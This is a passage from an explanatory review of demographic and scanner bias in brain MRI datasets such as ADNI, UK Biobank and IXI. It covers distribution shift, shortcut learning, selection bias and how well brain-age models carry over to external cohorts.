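One of those tests asks a person to listen to a short story and repeat it after a delay. ADNI uses it to sort people into diagnostic groups (Aisen, Donohue and colleagues, 2024, *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Clinical Core*). In ADNI 1, someone with 16 years of education who scored nine out of 25 could enter the normal group, whereas a score of eight was in the range for MCI or dementia. The cut-offs were lower for people with less schooling, but ADNI made no adjustment for ethnicity.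 People with the same years of schooling may have had teaching of very different quality, so the test could put a healthy person outside the normal range, and a model would then learn from an incorrect label.

The same clinical diagnosis, even if correct, may reflect different brain changes in different groups. Amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diagnosis, Ashford and colleagues found that the odds of having amyloid were 46% lower for Latino participants and 64% lower for Asian participants than for White participants. They warn that the Latino and Asian groups were small and unrepresentative, so the finding may not hold for Latino and Asian Americans in general.

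### Changes between phases

Aisen and colleagues describe the make-up of the new participants in each ADNI phase, ending with the first 50 people in ADNI4. The percentages below leave out people with missing race or ethnicity data.

| | ADNI 1 | ADNI GO | ADNI 2 | ADNI 3 | ADNI4 (first 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 819 | 131 | 790 | 692 | 50 |
| White | 93% | 91% | 92% | 78% | 56% |
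| Black | 5% | 3% | 4% | 15% | 23% |
| Asian | 2% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 15% |
| Hispanic or Latino, any race | 2% | 6% | 4% | 8% | 14% |
| Women | 42% | 46% | 48% | 55% | 68% |
| Mean years of education | 15.5 | 15.8 | 16.3 | 16.4 | 16.2 |

ADNI's ethnic make-up hardly changed for more than a decade. It shifted late in ADNI 3, after ADNI set up a diversity task force in 2020. The task force supported 13 clinics with tailored advertising and closer work with local communities. Rivera Mindt, Arentoft and colleagues (2024) report in *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative-4 (ADNI-4) Engagement Core* that 94% of the people who enrolled at those clinics during the two-year pilot came from under-represented groups. Ashford and colleagues counted 38 Black participants in ADNI 3 who were not Latino. Aisen and colleagues later counted 104 Black participants in that phase, Latino or not.

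Average education rose by almost a year between ADNI 1 and ADNI 3, and the first 50 people in ADNI4 all had at least 12 years of schooling.

The racial makeup of an ADNI training set therefore depends on which phase the scans come from. The sample is 93% White in ADNI 1 and 78% White in ADNI 3. The phases also differ in scanner strength, so a model's results could change between them for technical reasons.

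### ADNI4's target for new participants

ADNI says it aims to draw 50 to 60% of ADNI4's new participants from under-represented groups. Elsewhere, it mentions the phase's wider relevance to the North American population but gives no numerical target. Rivera Mindt and colleagues give the goal as at least 50%, and count people as under-represented if they belong to an ethnic minority, have 12 or fewer years of education, or live in a rural area.

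To reach these people, ADNI4 relaxed several rules. A study partner now needs only two hours of contact a week with the participant. Lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws spinal fluid through a needle in the lower back, is now optional. ADNI4 also accepts people with more symptoms of depression and more signs of vascular disease than before. It pays study partners as well as participants and gives more help with transport. It is also certifying clinics to run the tests in Spanish, and five had conditional approval when Rivera Mindt and colleagues wrote.

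ADNI4 still excludes people who can't have an MRI scan, live in a nursing home, have had major depression in the past year or have an unstable illness. It also excludes most people with another significant neurological disease, such as Parkinson's or multiple sclerosis. Hospitals see many such patients, but the training data for a model built on ADNI4 could still include few brains like theirs, even if the cohort matched the census on ethnicity and schooling.

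By 11 April 2024, ADNI4's clinics had enrolled 35 new people, and 21 of them (60%) were from under-represented groups. This was above the target, but with so few people the share could easily change. The parts of the definition also fared very differently:

- Eighteen people (51%) were from ethnic minorities.
- Five (14%) had 12 or fewer years of education, about the same share as in the earlier phases. Two of these five were also from ethnic minorities.
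- Nobody lived in a rural area.

Any of the three characteristics counts towards the target, so ADNI4 could meet it by enrolling well-educated city residents from ethnic minorities and still have few people with little schooling. The slightly later figures from Aisen and colleagues cover only 50 people. There seems to be no more recent breakdown of the clinic participants, so it is unclear whether ADNI4 has kept to its target as enrolment has grown.

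The target also applies only to new participants. ADNI4 plans to enrol 500 to 750 of them and to keep a similar number of people from earlier phases. If it enrols 750 and half are White, the White share of everyone ever enrolled in ADNI would fall from about 89% to 79%. Researchers who use all of ADNI's data will therefore have a mostly White sample for years, even if recruitment goes as planned.

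### The digital cohort and the TEAM sub-study

ADNI4 also recruits people online. They answer questionnaires and take a speech-based memory test at home, and ADNI invites some of them to a clinic. This digital cohort is much larger than the group of new clinic participants, but its members do not have scans unless they join the clinic study.

Miller, Diaz and colleagues report that, of the first 595 people in the digital cohort, 42% were from under-represented groups. Almost a third were Black, but only 4% had 12 or fewer years of education, a smaller share than in ADNI's clinics. Among people from under-represented groups, 40% finished the memory test, compared with 62% of the others. If ADNI relies on that test to choose whom to invite, it may miss some of the people it is trying to recruit.

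*Demographic Community-Focused Digital Advertising for Recruitment into the ADNI4 Digital Study* (Conti, Amaza and colleagues, 2025) describes the advertising behind this growth. By January 2025, it had brought in 5,931 people. Two communities, which the abstract does not name, supplied 22% and 32% of them, although they made up 13% and 11% of older residents in the areas concerned. However, clinics had screened only 18 people whom the researchers could trace to the campaigns.

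Miller, Saito and colleagues (2025), in a later report also titled *The ADNI4 Digital Study*, count 8,103 people who had enrolled online since June 2023. About 26% reported something that would exclude them from the clinic study, such as metal in the body. ADNI invited 693 people to a clinic, 313 accepted, and 54 had a screening visit, which is less than 1% of those who had enrolled online. Part of this drop is deliberate, because ADNI gives priority to people with signs of memory problems, but more than half of those it invited did not accept.

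The digital cohort is also unbalanced by sex. Ashish and Turner (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Remote Questionnaire and Speech Measures*, analysed 7,268 members who had completed the questionnaires and the memory test by July 2025, and 80% were women. Most participants in ADNI 1 were men.

ADNI has set up a separate sub-study, Together Exploring Aging Minds (TEAM), to reach people with little schooling or money. *Improving Generalizability of Clinical Research by Enrolling Low Socioeconomic Status Participants* describes the original plan to enrol 100 to 200 people, partly through primary care clinics in poor communities. According to ADNI, TEAM will take up to 200 people. They can join as patients of community health centres or, if they have 12 or fewer years of education, through community centres and outreach events.

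The protocol from ADNI (2025) provides for about 15 recruitment centres and 15 ADNI clinics. Some participants can do the interviews by phone and give blood at a local laboratory, so they don't need to travel to a research hospital. Brain scans are optional and are not repeated, and ADNI hopes that half the participants will have one. If TEAM fills every place and half its participants are scanned, it will add scans from about 100 people to a collection that already covers more than 2,400.

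## Why can a model trained on a narrow sample fail elsewhere?

A model learns how images and labels are related in its training data, and it can fail where that relationship is different. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. The harm depends on what has changed. Some shifts do no harm, a hospital can correct others with a simple calculation, and a few can be corrected only with new labels.

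Some notation helps to tell them apart. Let X be the image, Y the label (here a diagnosis), A the person's attributes, such as age, sex, ancestry and schooling, and M the scanner with its settings. Z is the real anatomy of the brain, which the image only approximates. P(Y given X) is the probability of the diagnosis among people with a particular image, and a diagnostic model tries to estimate it. If the disease changes the brain, the probability of any combination of the five is a product:

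P(A) × P(Y given A) × P(Z given A and Y) × P(M given A and Y) × P(X given Z and M)

From left to right, the factors describe who gets scanned, how common the disease is among them, what their brains look like, which scanner they go to, and what image that scanner produces. P(Y given X) depends on all five, so a change in any of them can make the model's estimates wrong.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, named the main shifts, and all three cohorts supply examples.

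| What differs | Name | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | Population shift | P(A), and so P(Z) | UK Biobank has scanned nobody under 40 |
| How common the disease is | Prevalence shift | P(Y) | ADNI recruits to fill its diagnostic groups |
| How the disease looks | Manifestation shift | P(Z given Y) | Amyloid is less common in ADNI's Asian and Latino participants than in White ones with the same diagnosis |
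| How doctors assign the label | Annotation shift | P(Y given X) | ADNI uses its own cut-offs on a story-recall test |
| The scanner or its settings | Acquisition shift | P(X given Z) | UK Biobank has one model of brain scanner, IXI has three |
| Who gets into the study | Sample selection | Potentially every factor | 5.5% of the people UK Biobank invited took part |

Castro and colleagues also separate tasks by the direction of cause and effect between the image and the label. Alzheimer's disease alters the brain and therefore the image, whereas an expert outlines a tumour by looking at the image. One way to tell which kind a task is would be to ask whether editing the image file before labelling would have changed the label. It would have changed the tumour outline, but not a laboratory result. A change in the people scanned is much less of a threat when the label comes from the image.

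### Different people

Suppose a model outlines the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. If experts everywhere draw its edge by the same rule, the correct outline for a given image does not depend on whether the patient is 50 or 80. P(A) can then change while P(Y given X) stays the same. Castro and colleagues conclude that the model carries over directly if it is flexible enough to learn the rule properly and its training data cover the kinds of brain it will be used on. Its performance outside that range is not guaranteed.

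Extrapolation means using a model outside the range of its training data. *Hybrid eTFCE-GRF* (2026), a paper on statistical methods for brain maps, reports ages from 44 to 85 in a random sample of 500 scanned UK Biobank members. IXI's ages run from 20 to 86. If a brain region kept its full size until 45 and then shrank steadily, a model trained on UK Biobank could use the region's size to estimate age very well, but it would give about 45 for every healthy adult younger than that. Testing it on held-out UK Biobank members would not reveal the problem, because they come from the same age range.

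Age prediction can also go wrong inside the training range. A scan never shows a person's age exactly, so a model that minimises its average error moves each estimate towards the average age in its training data. Suppose the training cohort has a mean age of 65 and a standard deviation of 8 years, close to UK Biobank's figures. If a scan on its own suggests an age of 85, with a typical error of 4 years, and both the ages and the errors follow a bell curve, the best estimate is 81. With IXI's mean of 49 and standard deviation of about 16, the best estimate would be about 83. The adjustment is smaller because IXI's ages are more spread out, even though its mean is further from 85.

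In the UK Biobank example, the pull reduces the total error across the cohort, but it makes ordinary brains look four years younger than they are in a clinic where the patients are 85. Researchers often treat the brain age gap (predicted age minus real age) as a sign of brain health, so they could mistake this effect for good health unless they correct for it.

### How common the disease is

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. The table shows the results of using a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 people in two places.

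| | Half are ill | A tenth are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 450 of 500 | 90 of 100 |
| Healthy people flagged | 50 of 500 | 90 of 900 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that a negative result is right | 90% | 99% |

The classifier works equally well in both places, but a doctor should trust a positive result much less in the second. Accuracy is 90% in both, so it does not show this difference. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, falls from 0.90 to 0.64. When sensitivity and specificity differ, accuracy also changes with prevalence. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that accuracy and F1 are among the most common measures in medical image analysis, so many published scores would change in a clinic where a different share of people have the disease.

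ADNI's mix of participants reflects its recruitment plan, so its share of people with dementia doesn't show how common dementia is in a memory clinic or among people of the same age. A researcher who leaves out the participants with MCI changes the mix again.

A change in prevalence makes a model's probabilities wrong but leaves its ranking of patients intact. A model is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives an 80% chance of disease, 80% are ill. Suppose a model is well calibrated on data in which half the people are ill, so a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If a hospital uses the model where only a tenth are ill, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. The true odds for a patient who scores 80% are then also nine times lower, at 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%. The odds for every other score fall by the same factor, so the order of the patients and the AUC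 stay the same.

The hospital can make this correction without retraining the model if it knows how common the disease is among its patients. It may also need a new cut-off, because an old score of 90% now corresponds to an even chance of disease. Finding out that a correction is needed can be harder. Castro and colleagues point out that scans in routine use arrive without confirmed labels, so the hospital can't simply count the errors.

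The correction also works only if people with and without the disease each look as they did in the training data. This is doubtful for ADNI, which excludes most people with another significant neurological disease. Its participants without Alzheimer's are mostly fairly healthy volunteers, while hospital patients without Alzheimer's include people with strokes, Parkinson's disease and other causes of memory loss. If these patients reduced specificity from 90% to 80%, only a third of positive results in the second clinic would be correct (90 true positives and 180 false ones), and adjusting for prevalence alone would not account for the drop in specificity.

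### How the disease looks, and how doctors diagnose it

Manifestation shift means that the same diagnosis is associated with different anatomy in different places. ADNI's amyloid results suggest this can also happen within one study. If some groups diagnosed with Alzheimer's have damaged blood vessels more often and amyloid less often, a model trained mainly on White participants may learn a pattern of brain shrinkage that fits those groups less well.

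Annotation shift occurs when the same brain would be labelled differently in another dataset. A clinic that replaced ADNI's story-recall test, or changed its cut-off, would give some of the same people a different diagnosis. Many UK Biobank diagnoses come from participants' own reports or their health records, whereas ADNI's clinics assess everyone for the study. A model trained on one cohort could therefore be less accurate on the other, even if it interpreted every scan correctly.

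*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes the most severe form of shift as a change in the link between image and label, for example when diagnostic criteria change. Neither knowing the prevalence nor having more unlabelled scans helps. Castro and colleagues see no general solution for annotation shift without knowing how the labelling differs, and suggest that experts may have to relabel some of the data.

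It can also be hard to tell which problem a hospital has. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) shows that P(Y given X) can change because the disease process differs, because some unmeasured cause is more common, or because of how people entered the study. All three can produce the same pattern in the data, but they need different remedies.

### Different scanners

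Acquisition shift occurs when a different scanner or scan setting makes the same brain look different. A weaker magnet gives a noisier image, and another manufacturer's pulse sequence changes the contrast between grey and white matter. If a model has learned to associate a thin cortex (the brain's outer layer) with old age, a blurred boundary between grey and white matter could make a healthy brain's cortex look thinner, and the model would then overestimate the person's age.

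UK Biobank's sites use matching scanners and differ mainly in calibration, so a model trained on their images has little chance to learn which differences come from the scanner. IXI's scanners vary more, but some scanned far more people than others. Of the 563 IXI participants in *Hybrid eTFCE-GRF*, 314 were scanned on the 1.5T Philips at Guy's, 181 on the 3T Philips at Hammersmith and only 68 on the GE machine.

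Researchers often call differences between hospitals "site effects", but *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) notes that "site" covers the people each centre recruited as well as the scanner and its settings. Outside test sets can also mix several changes. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) uses three public collections of eye photographs that differ in camera, disease prevalence and population at once, so a lower score on them can't show whether new software, a new cut-off or new training data would help.

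### Shortcut learning

Sometimes the scanner used is correlated with the diagnosis, and a model may then learn to recognise the scanner. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that is correlated with the answer in the training data but does not cause it. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of patients and healthy people, and 80% of the patients but only 20% of the healthy people were scanned at 1.5T. A model that detects only field strength will be right 80% of the time, and will do just as well on held-out people from the same dataset. At a hospital with one scanner, it will give everyone the same answer, and its balanced accuracy will fall to 50%.

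Pooling the public cohorts can create an even stronger shortcut. If a researcher takes healthy people from IXI and patients from ADNI, the model can use any difference between the two collections to predict the diagnosis, including the scanners and an average age gap of 26 years. It could score almost perfectly without learning anything about Alzheimer's.

Image processing can also create a shortcut. Researchers commonly use software to remove the skull from a scan before training. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) tested networks on images with and without this step, and on versions reduced to two brightness levels, which removes most of the texture of grey and white matter. Accuracy hardly changed. The networks relied on volume and shape rather than texture, particularly the brain outline created by the skull-removal software.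 That outline may partly reflect the disease, since Alzheimer's shrinks the brain. But it also depends on the software, so a hospital that processes its scans differently could get different results.

Models can also use personal attributes as shortcuts. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) found that networks can identify race and sex from brain MRI and use them when classifying Alzheimer's. But *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model's ability to identify an attribute does not prove that it uses the attribute for diagnosis. A better test changes the suspected clue while keeping the biology fixed, for example by scanning the same people on two machines. ADNI 1 includes paired 1.5T and 3T scans of this kind.

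### How selection creates an association

Recruitment can make two unrelated traits look related. Suppose 100,000 people are split evenly into four groups by whether they are educated and whether they are healthy, so the two traits are independent. People who are both educated and healthy are the most likely to volunteer.

| Group | People | Share who take part | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educated and healthy | 25,000 | 20% | 5,000 |
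| Educated and unhealthy | 25,000 | 10% | 2,500 |
| Less educated and healthy | 25,000 | 10% | 2,500 |
| Less educated and unhealthy | 25,000 | 2% | 500 |

In the population, half of the more educated people and half of the less educated people are healthy. Among participants, 67% of the more educated are healthy (5,000 of 7,500), compared with 83% of the less educated (2,500 of 3,000). A researcher who looked only at the participants would conclude that education goes with worse health. This pattern appears because less educated people seldom volunteer unless they are healthy.

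Participation is a collider here, meaning that two factors both affect it. Studying only participants can create a false association between them. A larger study with the same recruitment would still have this false association, but would measure it more precisely.

The result depends on the exact rates. If 5% of the last group took part instead of 2%, that group would supply 1,250 participants, and 67% of participants would be healthy at both levels of education. The study would still exaggerate how healthy and educated the population is, but it would correctly find no association between the two. Selection leaves an association unchanged when each trait multiplies the chance of taking part by a fixed amount, whatever the other trait is.

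Castro and colleagues apply the same reasoning to images. Choosing people only by their diagnosis causes a prevalence shift, and discarding scans only for poor image quality causes something like an acquisition shift. Selecting on both the image and the label, or on their causes, is more difficult to deal with because it can create a link between the two that doesn't exist outside the sample. UK Biobank is at risk of this because health affects both who comes for a scan and what the scan looks like.

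### Must a study be representative?

Epidemiologists have argued for years about how much such selection matters. In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) accept that opinion polls and public-health work may need representative samples, but reject representativeness as a general aim of science. They note that immunologists deliberately choose very atypical hamsters rather than a typical group. UK Biobank's leaders similarly argue that a large and varied enough cohort can show how risk factors relate to disease, even if it can't show how common either is.

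Batty, Gale and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank*, compared hazard ratios in UK Biobank with those in 18 English and Scottish health surveys, which had an average response rate of 68%. A hazard ratio shows how many times higher the death rate is in one group than in another. After adjustment for age and sex, the ratio for death from cardiovascular disease in people who had ever smoked was 2.04 in UK Biobank and 1.99 in the surveys. All 17 risk factors were associated with these deaths in the same direction in both sources. The overall agreement was close, although some associations differed in strength and smoking was more weakly associated with lung cancer deaths in UK Biobank.

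van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared UK Biobank with census records for the population it had invited, and all 21 of the associations they tested differed. In the census, people born before 1950 were about five percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health. In UK Biobank, they were slightly less likely. Older people in poor health had presumably stayed at home.

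The two studies' findings differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Batty and colleagues chose well-established causes of death and adjusted for age and sex. van Alten and colleagues used simple pairs of traits such as age, work, education and health, several of which strongly affect who volunteers. When they gave under-represented people more weight and looked at deaths, most lifestyle associations changed little, as Batty and colleagues would have expected. Physical activity was the exception, with the hazard ratio for people who did none, compared with those who did more than seven and a half hours a week, rising from 1.34 to 2.03.

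Weighting UK Biobank to correct for who volunteered also changes some genetic estimates more than others. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (Schoeler, Speed and colleagues, 2023) used a health survey to weight the cohort. Among the genetic variants with clear effects, a quarter had estimates at least 20% smaller after weighting, and 17% had estimates at least 20% larger. The study found no evidence that any effect changed direction. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2025) used census weights. The effects of known variants rose by only 2% for height, which has little influence on who volunteers, but by 11% for years of education, which has a large influence, and by 18% for weekly drinks.

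Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, conclude that both sides are partly right. To estimate the size of an effect in a population, a sample needs to match that population only in the other factors that alter the effect. An unusual sample may be better for studying how those factors work, because it can include plenty of people with rare combinations of traits. Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, similarly proposes that researchers name the population they care about and judge how well each finding carries over to it.

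This defence of unrepresentative samples is weaker for a predictive model than for research into causes. A researcher studying smoking tries to isolate its effect, but a model uses any association that improves its predictions, including those that recruitment created. A model can also predict the wrong probabilities even if the hazard ratio is the same in the sample and the public. Suppose that 5% of non-smokers and 10% of smokers in a healthy cohort die within some period, compared with 10% and 20% in the public. Smoking doubles the risk in both. A model trained on the cohort and applied to the public would correctly rank smokers above non-smokers but predict half the true risk for both groups. This is a realistic worry with UK Biobank because its members have a low death rate.

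### When a narrow sample does no harm

A narrow training sample is harmless if the model is used on people and scanners like those in its training data. For example, researchers may train a model on part of UK Biobank and use it to measure brain regions in the rest. A narrow sample can also be harmless when the people are different, if the link between image and label stays the same and the training scans cover the anatomy and image quality found in the new scans. UK Biobank over-represents home owners, for instance, but this need not affect a model that outlines the hippocampus unless the training data lacks brains or scans like those of renters.

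An unrepresentative sample can be an advantage. A random sample of 2,000 older Americans would include far fewer people with dementia than ADNI does, so a model would have fewer cases to learn from. UK Biobank's identical scanners also help researchers detect small differences between brains that a mixture of scanners might hide.

A narrow test sample is harder to justify than a narrow training sample. If a model trained only on UK Biobank also works on varied patients and scanners elsewhere, its narrow training did no visible harm there. Testing it on more UK Biobank participants can't show this, however many there are.

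## How well do models trained on UK Biobank work on other brain scans?

Models trained on UK Biobank are usually less accurate on brain scans from elsewhere. Tests on outside scans usually measure how well the models predict age or sex, because almost every cohort records both. In published tests, the average error in age prediction rises by between half a year and more than three years. Some of the largest losses in accuracy occurred among healthy volunteers in London and Dallas, so differences in scanners and image processing probably cause much of the problem.

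### Three networks and four cohorts

*Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI* (Juglan, Ligero and colleagues, 2026) trained three kinds of neural network to tell men from women and, separately, to estimate age, using T1-weighted scans from 34,918 UK Biobank participants. The training scans came from Cheadle, Reading and Bristol, and the 12,472 people scanned in Newcastle were the internal test set. External validation used people aged 40 to 70 from three other cohorts: the Dallas Lifespan Brain Study, the healthy volunteers in the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (PPMI), and IXI.

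The smallest network, SFCN, is a convolutional network, which detects local patterns by sliding small filters across the image. DenseNet is a deeper convolutional network, and the Swin Transformer is a newer design. The last two columns of the table give SFCN's results for age, including the correlation between estimated and real age (1 is perfect).

| Test cohort | People | Sex AUC, SFCN | Sex AUC, DenseNet | Sex AUC, Swin | Age MAE, SFCN (years) | Age correlation, SFCN |
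|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, Newcastle | 12,472 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.66 | 0.89 |
| Dallas | 132 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 4.98 | 0.70 |
| PPMI | 108 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 5.13 | 0.59 |
| IXI | 319 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 5.81 | 0.55 |

All three networks separated men from women almost perfectly in the internal test in Newcastle, so a developer relying on that test would have had no practical reason to prefer one and might have chosen the Swin Transformer. In Dallas, that network would have ranked a randomly chosen man and woman in the wrong order about one time in three.

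SFCN was also the best at predicting age. DenseNet's estimates had almost no correlation with real age even in Newcastle, where its error of 6.32 years was about what a constant guess would give, so it is a useful baseline. SFCN's error was 58% smaller than DenseNet's in Newcastle but only 20% smaller in IXI (5.81 years against 7.29). All three networks had the same training settings, which may have put the larger ones at a slight disadvantage. Other settings improved the larger networks somewhat but hardly changed the ranking.

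The preprint *Three-dimensional end-to-end deep learning for brain MRI analysis* (Juglan, Ligero and colleagues, 2025) has the same main results and adds a harder task. The researchers tried to identify, from brain scans, UK Biobank participants who had already had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, or would have one later. The AUCs were 0.57 and 0.53, close to guessing, so a network design that estimates age well may still be poor at detecting disease.

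### What the Newcastle test can and can't rule out

The Newcastle result shows that SFCN had not simply memorised its training scans, and makes it unlikely that the network depended on quirks of one machine. But Newcastle uses the same scanner model, settings, image processing and recruitment as the other centres, so the result does not show how well SFCN would work with another manufacturer's scanner, a weaker magnet or people who would not have volunteered.

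The outside tests changed all of these at once, along with the image processing. UK Biobank's images went through its own processing pipeline, whereas Juglan and colleagues prepared the other scans themselves, using separate software to align the brain and remove the skull. Networks can respond to the brain outline that such software leaves, so some of the loss may come from this step.

The outside samples were small, so the results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the age error in PPMI runs from 4.4 to 5.9 years. The intervals for the three outside cohorts overlap, so the order of their errors is uncertain. All three are far above UK Biobank's interval of 2.63 to 2.69 years.

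Differences in age spread explain little of the increase in error. The standard deviation of age was 7.5 years in Newcastle and 8.6 in IXI. If the error had grown in proportion, it would have risen from 2.66 to about 3.1 years, but it rose to 5.81. In PPMI, the age spread was almost the same as in Newcastle, yet the error was nearly double.

Juglan and colleagues give the UK Biobank participants a mean age of 55 and a range of 40 to 71, which matches their ages when they joined the study, on average about nine years before the scan. *Accelerated brain ageing during the COVID-19 pandemic* gives a mean of 62.6 for a healthy UK Biobank training group. If SFCN learned from recruitment ages, it would tend to underestimate ages in other cohorts by about nine years. But a constant error of nine years would produce an MAE of at least nine, and the MAEs on other cohorts are between five and six. Either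 something else partly cancelled the effect, or the researchers trained the model on ages at scan and reported ages at recruitment.

The evidence points towards the scanners and processing as the cause of the loss in IXI. IXI is British, like UK Biobank, so nationality can't be the main cause. Its volunteers were also healthy, like most of UK Biobank's, but many were scanned on 1.5T machines and none on the Siemens machines that UK Biobank uses. IXI's London volunteers could still differ from UK Biobank's in ancestry or education.

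Juglan and colleagues checked whether SFCN worked equally well across age and sex groups. Its age error in IXI was 5.54 years for women and 6.23 for men, and its accuracy at telling the sexes apart varied little with age. They describe the bias as minimal, but some of the groups were too small to support this. For PPMI participants in their forties, the confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.62 to 1.00. They did not compare ethnic groups, although *Analysing race and sex bias in brain age prediction* (2023) does so for another network. They name limited diversity as a weakness of their training data.

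They also mapped which parts of the brain most influenced SFCN's age estimates. The maps looked similar in all four cohorts, which suggests that the network may have learned general features of anatomy. But its error roughly doubled outside UK Biobank, so similar maps are weak evidence that a model will work in other cohorts.

### Tests in Germany, Japan, Singapore and China

Jawinski, Forstbach and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller loss of accuracy in *Genome-wide analysis of brain age identifies 59 associated loci*. They trained their model on 32,634 UK Biobank members of White British ancestry. Its MAE was 3.09 years within that group and 3.56 years among 1,833 adults in Leipzig. The correlation between predicted and real age was 0.86 in both groups.

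The model's inputs may explain this. Jawinski and colleagues used standard software to make maps of grey and white matter, then combined several simpler learning methods instead of training a neural network on whole images. Such maps remove much of the difference in brightness between scanners. The Leipzig participants were also aged 45 to 80, almost the same range as UK Biobank participants when they were scanned.

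Jawinski and colleagues also tested the model on a mixed-ancestry group of 21,881 other UK Biobank members, and the error was 3.12 years. This is weak evidence of how ancestry affects the error, because only 1,458 of them were not of European descent. If the error for those people had been a year larger than for everyone else, the overall error would have risen by only 0.07 years.

Accuracy fell more on Japanese scans. In *A deep learning model for brain age prediction*, Dartora, Marseglia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on healthy people from UK Biobank, ADNI, AIBL and a cohort in the Canary Islands. One version of the network predicted age with an error of 2.66 years in UK Biobank and 2.40 in ADNI. In two cohorts it had not been trained on, the error was 5.30 years in the Japanese J-ADNI and 3.67 in the European AddNeuroMed.

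Part of the difference seems to come from outside the brain rather than from Japanese brain anatomy. When Dartora and colleagues removed the skull and other tissue from the images and retrained the network, the Japanese error fell to 4.14 years, while the UK Biobank error rose to 3.03. The networks trained on whole heads had made some use of the area around the eyes. Dartora and colleagues suggest that the heavier processing removed differences in skull shape and uneven brightness between the cohorts.

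Results were more encouraging for older people in Singapore. *Rate of brain aging associates with future executive function* (Cheng, Yue and colleagues, 2025) applied an existing SFCN model to two Singaporean cohorts without adjusting it. The model had been trained on 34,285 scans from 21 datasets, mostly of White people. Its error was 3.47 years in healthy Chinese volunteers and 3.99 years in a group of Chinese, Malay and Indian participants who averaged six years of schooling. Two thirds of this second group had some cognitive impairment. Fine-tuning on local scans reduced the errors only slightly, to 3.27 and 3.32 years.

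The same model performed poorly on Singaporean children aged 4 to 11. It barely distinguished the younger ones by age, and the correlation between its estimates and real age was 0.54. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.94. Its original training data included few very young children of any background, which probably mattered more than ethnicity.

A narrow age range may also explain an apparent failure in China. *Predicting brain-age from raw T1-weighted Magnetic Resonance Imaging data* (2021) describes a network trained on German scans and then adapted to 179 people from Beijing Normal University. The MAE was only 1.44 years, but that was 0.75 of the standard deviation of their ages, and guessing the same age for everyone would score about 0.8. The paper attributes the poor result to ethnicity. But they were all between 18 and 28, and brains change so little over those years that the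 network might have done as badly with German students. *An Uncertainty-Aware, Shareable and Transparent Neural Network Architecture for Brain-Age Modeling* (2021) also reports failure in a Chinese sample and suggests that more varied training data would help.

A model does not necessarily lose accuracy on scans from another continent. In *OpenMAP-BrainAge*, Kan, Jones and Oishi (2025) trained a model on ADNI and OASIS-3, both North American. Its error was 3.65 years on held-out participants and 3.54 years on AIBL, which is Australian but follows a scanning protocol similar to ADNI's. Most of the other networks they tried were less accurate on AIBL than on the held-out participants, with errors 0.14 to 0.61 years higher. SFCN lost much more accuracy between UK Biobank and IXI, which are from the same country but used different scanners.

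There seems to be no comparable test of a UK Biobank-trained brain-age model in an African cohort.

### Does more varied training data help?

Cheng and colleagues used a model with the same design as Juglan and colleagues' best network and almost the same number of training scans. The main difference was that its scans came from 21 datasets instead of one. Its errors in Singapore were one to two years smaller than that network's errors in most of its outside tests. But the Singaporeans' ages were less spread out, which makes small errors easier to get. Divided by the standard deviation of age, the errors were about 0.5 to 0.6 in Singapore and 0.6 to 0.7 in the other tests, so the advantage of the varied training set is modest.

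*Robust brain age estimation from structural MRI with contrastive learning* (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison, using the same outside test before and after adding training data. The first training set was OpenBHB, which pools healthy people from ten public sources, including IXI. The second added healthy participants from ADNI, OASIS-3 and the ICBM dataset. With ordinary training, the extra data cut the error in predicted age from 4.18 to 2.43 years at scanning sites the network had never seen, and from 2.67 to 2.42 years at familiar sites, almost closing the gap between them.

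The improvement was similar, from 3.76 to 2.25 years, with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to people of similar age. However, the training scans increased from 3,984 to 10,590 as they became more varied, so the study can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The added scans also included many older people, whereas the average age in OpenBHB is 25. Ethnic diversity remained limited.

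*Multi-Cohort Federated Learning Shows Synergy in Mortality Prediction* found the same pattern within the Netherlands. A model trained on the Rotterdam Study had an error of 4.21 years on other Rotterdam participants and 6.45 years in the Maastricht Study. A model trained on the Maastricht Study had an error of 4.72 years in Maastricht and 7.29 years in Rotterdam. The researchers then trained a joint model on both cohorts by federated learning, which shares the model's parameters between sites but not the scans. In a third cohort, from Leiden, the joint model's error was 4.60 years, about a year less than either local model's. In Maastricht, though, its error was 5.59 years, higher than that of the model trained there.

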